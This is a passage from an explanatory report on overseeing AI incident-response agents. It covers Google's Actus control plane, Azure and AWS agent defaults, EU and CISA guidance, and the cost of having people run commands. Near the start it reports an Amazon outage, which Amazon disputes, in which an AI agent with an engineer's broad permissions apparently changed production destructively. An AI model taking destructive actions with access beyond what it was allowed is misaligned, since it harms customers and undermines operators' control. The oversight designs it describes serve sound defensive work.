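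Amazon disputes much of this. In a statement, it attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted AWS about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected."

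The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

The two accounts of the December outage agree about the permissions. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same access, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake by hand, but that is also a reason to doubt that human execution would have helped, since an engineer with those permissions could have pasted the same destructive command.

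In both cases, the agent had permission to change production. With read-only credentials, neither agent could have deleted anything, but both could still have read logs and metrics. The incidents are therefore good evidence for restricting changes, but not for requiring a person to run each query.

### Google's control plane

Google has published one of the most detailed designs for letting agents change production systems. In it, Papapanagiotou and colleagues give every agent its own identity, separate from any employee's, and only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. If agents used their developers' standing credentials, a single mistaken prompt could bring down Google's services worldwide. Separate identities also let Google trace each action to the agent that took it.

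AI Operator, the agent that investigates incidents and selects mitigations, can't run a script on the infrastructure directly. It has to send a request to a separate control plane called Actus. Suppose it wants to drain a cell, which means directing traffic away from one group of servers. The request goes through several steps:

1. Actus gives the agent a list of the mitigation tools available to it.
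2. The agent requests a drain, and Actus fills in the details to produce a specific plan.
3. Actus does a dry run and checks that the action relates to an open incident and that no other action is in progress that might conflict with it. Google's tools also verify that the remaining servers have enough capacity, and enforce a global rate limit.
4. If the risk is low, the agent has permission to act alone, and the checks pass, the drain goes ahead.
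5. Actus monitors the infrastructure to see whether the drain worked. AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't.

An action's risk depends on conditions at the time. Draining a cell may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when the region's traffic peaks. If Actus finds a high risk score or unusual conditions in production, it downgrades the request from L3, where the agent acts alone, to L2, where an engineer must approve the action.

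This uses people's attention better than asking them to approve everything. An engineer who sees requests only when something is unusual has a reason to read them, which may not be true after approving 50 routine ones. But the downgrade works only if the risk score is accurate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus blocks or downgrades a request, or how often it lets a harmful one through.

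The capacity checks block the removal of essential servers, whether a person or an agent attempts it. They resemble the limit that AWS added after its 2017 storage outage, when an engineer removed too many servers by mistake.

In a major outage, engineers can use Google's "Red Button" to pause agents' actions already under way, block new ones, or revoke L3 permission everywhere. Revoking L3 permission lets agents keep investigating and suggesting fixes, but requires a person to approve every change.

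Agents start at L2 and can reach L3 only for specific, well-defined situations. They must first succeed consistently on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right response. Google also tests its agents every night on recent incidents. An agent gets credit for a mitigation only if every detail is correct, including which program to roll back and to which version. This is much stricter than many of the benchmarks, which an agent can pass by naming the right service.

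Few companies could build all of this, but some parts are becoming available to buy. In December 2026, AWS announced a service that gives every agent its own verifiable identity and credentials (ITPro, *Trust and security top of mind*, 2026). It also previewed Greenlight, a tool that turns plain-language instructions into rules that software can check separately from the model (ETV Bharat, *AWS re:Invent 20926*, 2026). This could make a written instruction enforceable, although somebody still has to confirm that the rule matches the instruction's meaning.

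A smaller team could also separate the power to propose a change from the power to apply it, as Bilal and colleagues do. In the checkout incident, the agent could write the exact rollback command without having permission to run it. Bilal and colleagues recommend a written contract for each level of autonomy, listing the tools an agent may use, the evidence it must provide, the checks it can't bypass, and how to undo its actions.

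All of these controls are for changes. When Google's agents only investigate, they query production without asking anyone to approve each command.

### Default settings in Azure and AWS

Microsoft and Amazon sell agents that investigate incidents in their clouds, and the agents' default settings differ most in how they handle changes. Amazon renamed its product from AWS DevOps Agent to AWS Ops Agent in December 2026.

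| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only queries | Run without approval if the agent has permission | On by default |
| Changes to cloud resources | Need approval in Review mode, but not in Autonomous mode | Off by default; if a company turns them on, each needs approval |
| Default for a new incident response plan | Autonomous | Changes stay off |
| Deleting resources | Possible if the agent has permission | Refused, even with approval |

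Azure's defaults are easy to misread. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent's overall setting is Review, in which the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. But this setting applies only when there isn't a more specific one, and each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous.

Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but a customer who creates a response plan and keeps the default gets an agent that can change production without approval, provided it has the necessary permissions.

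Customers can add another safeguard by giving the agent's own account only Reader permission. The agent then has to ask an administrator to authorize a change with the administrator's credentials. Microsoft states that the agent doesn't keep the administrator's permissions afterwards. A cautious customer could use both Reader permission and Review mode, so that one wrong setting wouldn't be enough to cause an outage.

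Review mode applies to operations on Azure's infrastructure, but not to sending emails, posting messages or querying outside data sources. A company worried about an agent leaking customer data in a message has to set a separate rule for the messaging tool.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of action that people always approve. This is a weak test, because people approve almost everything. Checking whether each recommendation turned out to be right, as Google does, would be better.

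AWS is more restrictive. AWS's *What's new* shows that on August 25, 2026, the agent gained the ability to change a customer's resources, and that this ability is off by default. An engineer's test published three days later, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), describes three limits that apply at once. The customer assigns the agent a role, which sets the most it could ever do. AWS also maintains a list of supported operations. When a person approves one of these, the agent gets temporary credentials that cover only that operation.

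The role itself can be very broad. AWS's ready-made policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows almost everything except changes to accounts, identities and credentials. Companies that use it rely on AWS's software to apply the narrower limits. They can instead write a stricter policy, and any operation outside it will then fail even if somebody approves it.

Takayama tested two simulated faults. In the first, a database was unreachable because somebody had removed a firewall rule. The agent planned to restore the rule, and the role allowed it, but the operation wasn't on AWS's list, so the agent couldn't do it. In the second, a network route was missing. Takayama approved the change, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. The first test shows that a strict list can block good repairs as well as bad ones.

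AWS also refuses some operations even when a person has approved them. The agent won't delete databases or servers, or change the boundaries on its own permissions. Anyone who wants to delete something has to do it with their own credentials. AWS therefore requires human execution only for a small set of changes that can be impossible to undo.

AWS permits some access that is more sensitive than "read-only" implies. Since August 2026, customers have been able to add permission to decrypt data. AWS also warns that the agent doesn't filter personal information out of its summaries, and advises customers to remove such information before it reaches their logs.

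Theofilos Papapanagiotou, an engineer at Amazon, proposes a similar division between reading and writing in the talk *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*. The talk, which is unconnected with the Google paper by Ioannis Papapanagiotou, recommends read-only access by default. Any change would need a dry-run preview, a stated reason, a link to a ticket and a person's confirmation.

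### Working out when human execution pays

Making a person run a command costs time and sometimes prevents harm. It pays when:

chance of harm × chance the person catches it × loss > cost of delay

Suppose the online shop loses $1,000 for every minute that checkout is down. At 45 seconds of handling, each command that a person runs costs $750. Suppose also that a harmful command would cause a loss of $500,000. All of these figures are illustrative, including the chances in the table:

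| | Chance of harm | Chance the person catches it | Expected saving | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine query | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | $10 | $750 |
| Risky command | 1 in 100 | 50% | $2,500 | $750 |

Having a person run the routine query costs 75 times as much as it saves, while having a person run the risky command saves more than three times its cost. At this loss and delay, if the person catches half of all harmful commands, they should run any command with more than about a 1 in 333 chance of doing harm, rather than leaving it to the agent. If they catch only a fifth, the threshold rises to about 1 in 133.

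A team can use a command's load, reversibility and sensitivity to estimate the chance that it will cause harm. The chance that a person catches a bad command is harder to estimate, and teams will probably overestimate it.

The calculation compares human execution with having no safeguard, which is rarely the real choice. If an automatic check already blocks 89% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's classifier did in its test, the risky command's chance of causing harm falls to about 1 in 900, and the expected saving from human execution falls from $2,500 to $275. That saving is less than the cost of the delay, even if the person catches half of what the check misses. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the classifier's misses.

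Having a human approve commands may also be cheaper than having a human run them. If reading and approving a command takes 15 seconds, the delay costs $250 instead of $750. Human execution would then be worth the extra $500 only if pasting a command made people noticeably better at spotting a bad one, and nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

The result changes when customers aren't waiting. If a fault affects only an internal report, 45 seconds might cost only the engineer's time, or $1.25 at $100 an hour. The $10 expected saving on a routine query then exceeds the cost. A company could reasonably require people to run commands during a minor problem in working hours, and let the agent run the same commands when checkout is failing.

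The formula leaves out the value of learning. Having a human run the routine query would be justified only if the engineer learned something worth at least $740 from each command. For the six commands in the checkout incident, the total is $4,440, enough to pay for about 44 hours of practice at $100 an hour. An engineer would almost certainly learn more from that much practice than from pasting six commands.

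### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight of AI. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

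Most agents that investigate incidents probably aren't high-risk under the Act. The relevant category covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services, data centers and internet exchange points. The Act's introductory text describes a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and property, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count.

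An agent that reads an online shop's checkout logs is therefore very unlikely to qualify, but one that manages fire protection in a data center might. Whether a cloud provider's operations agent qualifies could depend on what it controls. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027.

Even where Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it doesn't require a person to run each command. It does require human verification when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data. At least two qualified people must usually verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no similar rule for operating infrastructure.

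The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Australia and several other countries have published voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers computers that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and water treatment plants, so it applies to an online shop only by analogy.

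The guidance recommends keeping people in the loop for important decisions and ensuring that systems fail safely. It also warns that operators who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it stops working. It favors sending data out of the control network to the AI over giving the AI lasting access to that network. Much like read-only credentials, this protects the equipment because the AI can analyze the data but cannot send commands back.

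Neither the Act nor the guidance requires humans to run diagnostic commands. Both focus more on whether people can understand, overrule and stop an AI system. A company may still face stricter rules from a customer's contract, an industry regulator or its own policy on changes to production.

### Letting the agent run commands while people learn

When a team lets an agent query production, the simplest way to keep its engineers thinking is to show them every command beside its full result. In the checkout incident, the engineer would see the query that counted connections and the table it returned before reading the agent's conclusion about version 2.41. Aires recommends tying each major claim to data that people can check.

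Engineers should be able to run the same commands as the agent. In Theofilos Papapanagiotou's design, people and agents use the same tools to search logs, metrics and recent deployments, but each has separate credentials. An engineer could repeat the agent's connection count, or change the query to see how the result changes. They would also know how to run the query when the agent was unavailable.

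The other part of the design is to ask for the engineer's hypothesis first. This need not delay the investigation. Suppose the agent takes 100 seconds to run its queries, as in the earlier example, and the engineer is already at a computer when the alert fires. While the agent works, the tool could show the error graph and ask what the engineer suspects and what result would prove them wrong.

If the engineer arrives five minutes later, the agent has already finished its diagnosis, so asking the engineer questions first would delay the response. For a serious incident, the tool should show the diagnosis immediately and let the engineer skip the questions. At the illustrative rate of $1,000 a minute, a 30-second pause costs $500. For minor incidents, the team could make the questions compulsory.

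Aires's team allows an agent to help within each phase of an incident but requires human judgment before moving from analysis to mitigation. The tool could then prompt the engineer to write one sentence explaining why a rollback is better than a restart. An engineer who can't explain this probably isn't ready to approve the rollback. The sentence would also be a better record of the decision than a name beside a pasted command.

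Some of the learning can happen after the incident is over. Since October 2026, AWS customers have been able to "fork" an investigation, which means going back to any message in it and following a different line of inquiry. A new engineer could return to the point where the reporting job looked like the cause, choose the next query themselves and compare their path with the agent's. Checkout would already be working again, so the engineer could take their time.

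The saved hypotheses would also help the team monitor its skills. If engineers named the right cause in half of the incidents last year but only a quarter of similar ones this year, the team might need more drills. The team could also check the agent's record to see whether it was making the same mistakes as the engineers. Managers shouldn't use the hypotheses to judge individual performance, because an engineer who fears a bad score will write something vague or wait for the agent's answer.
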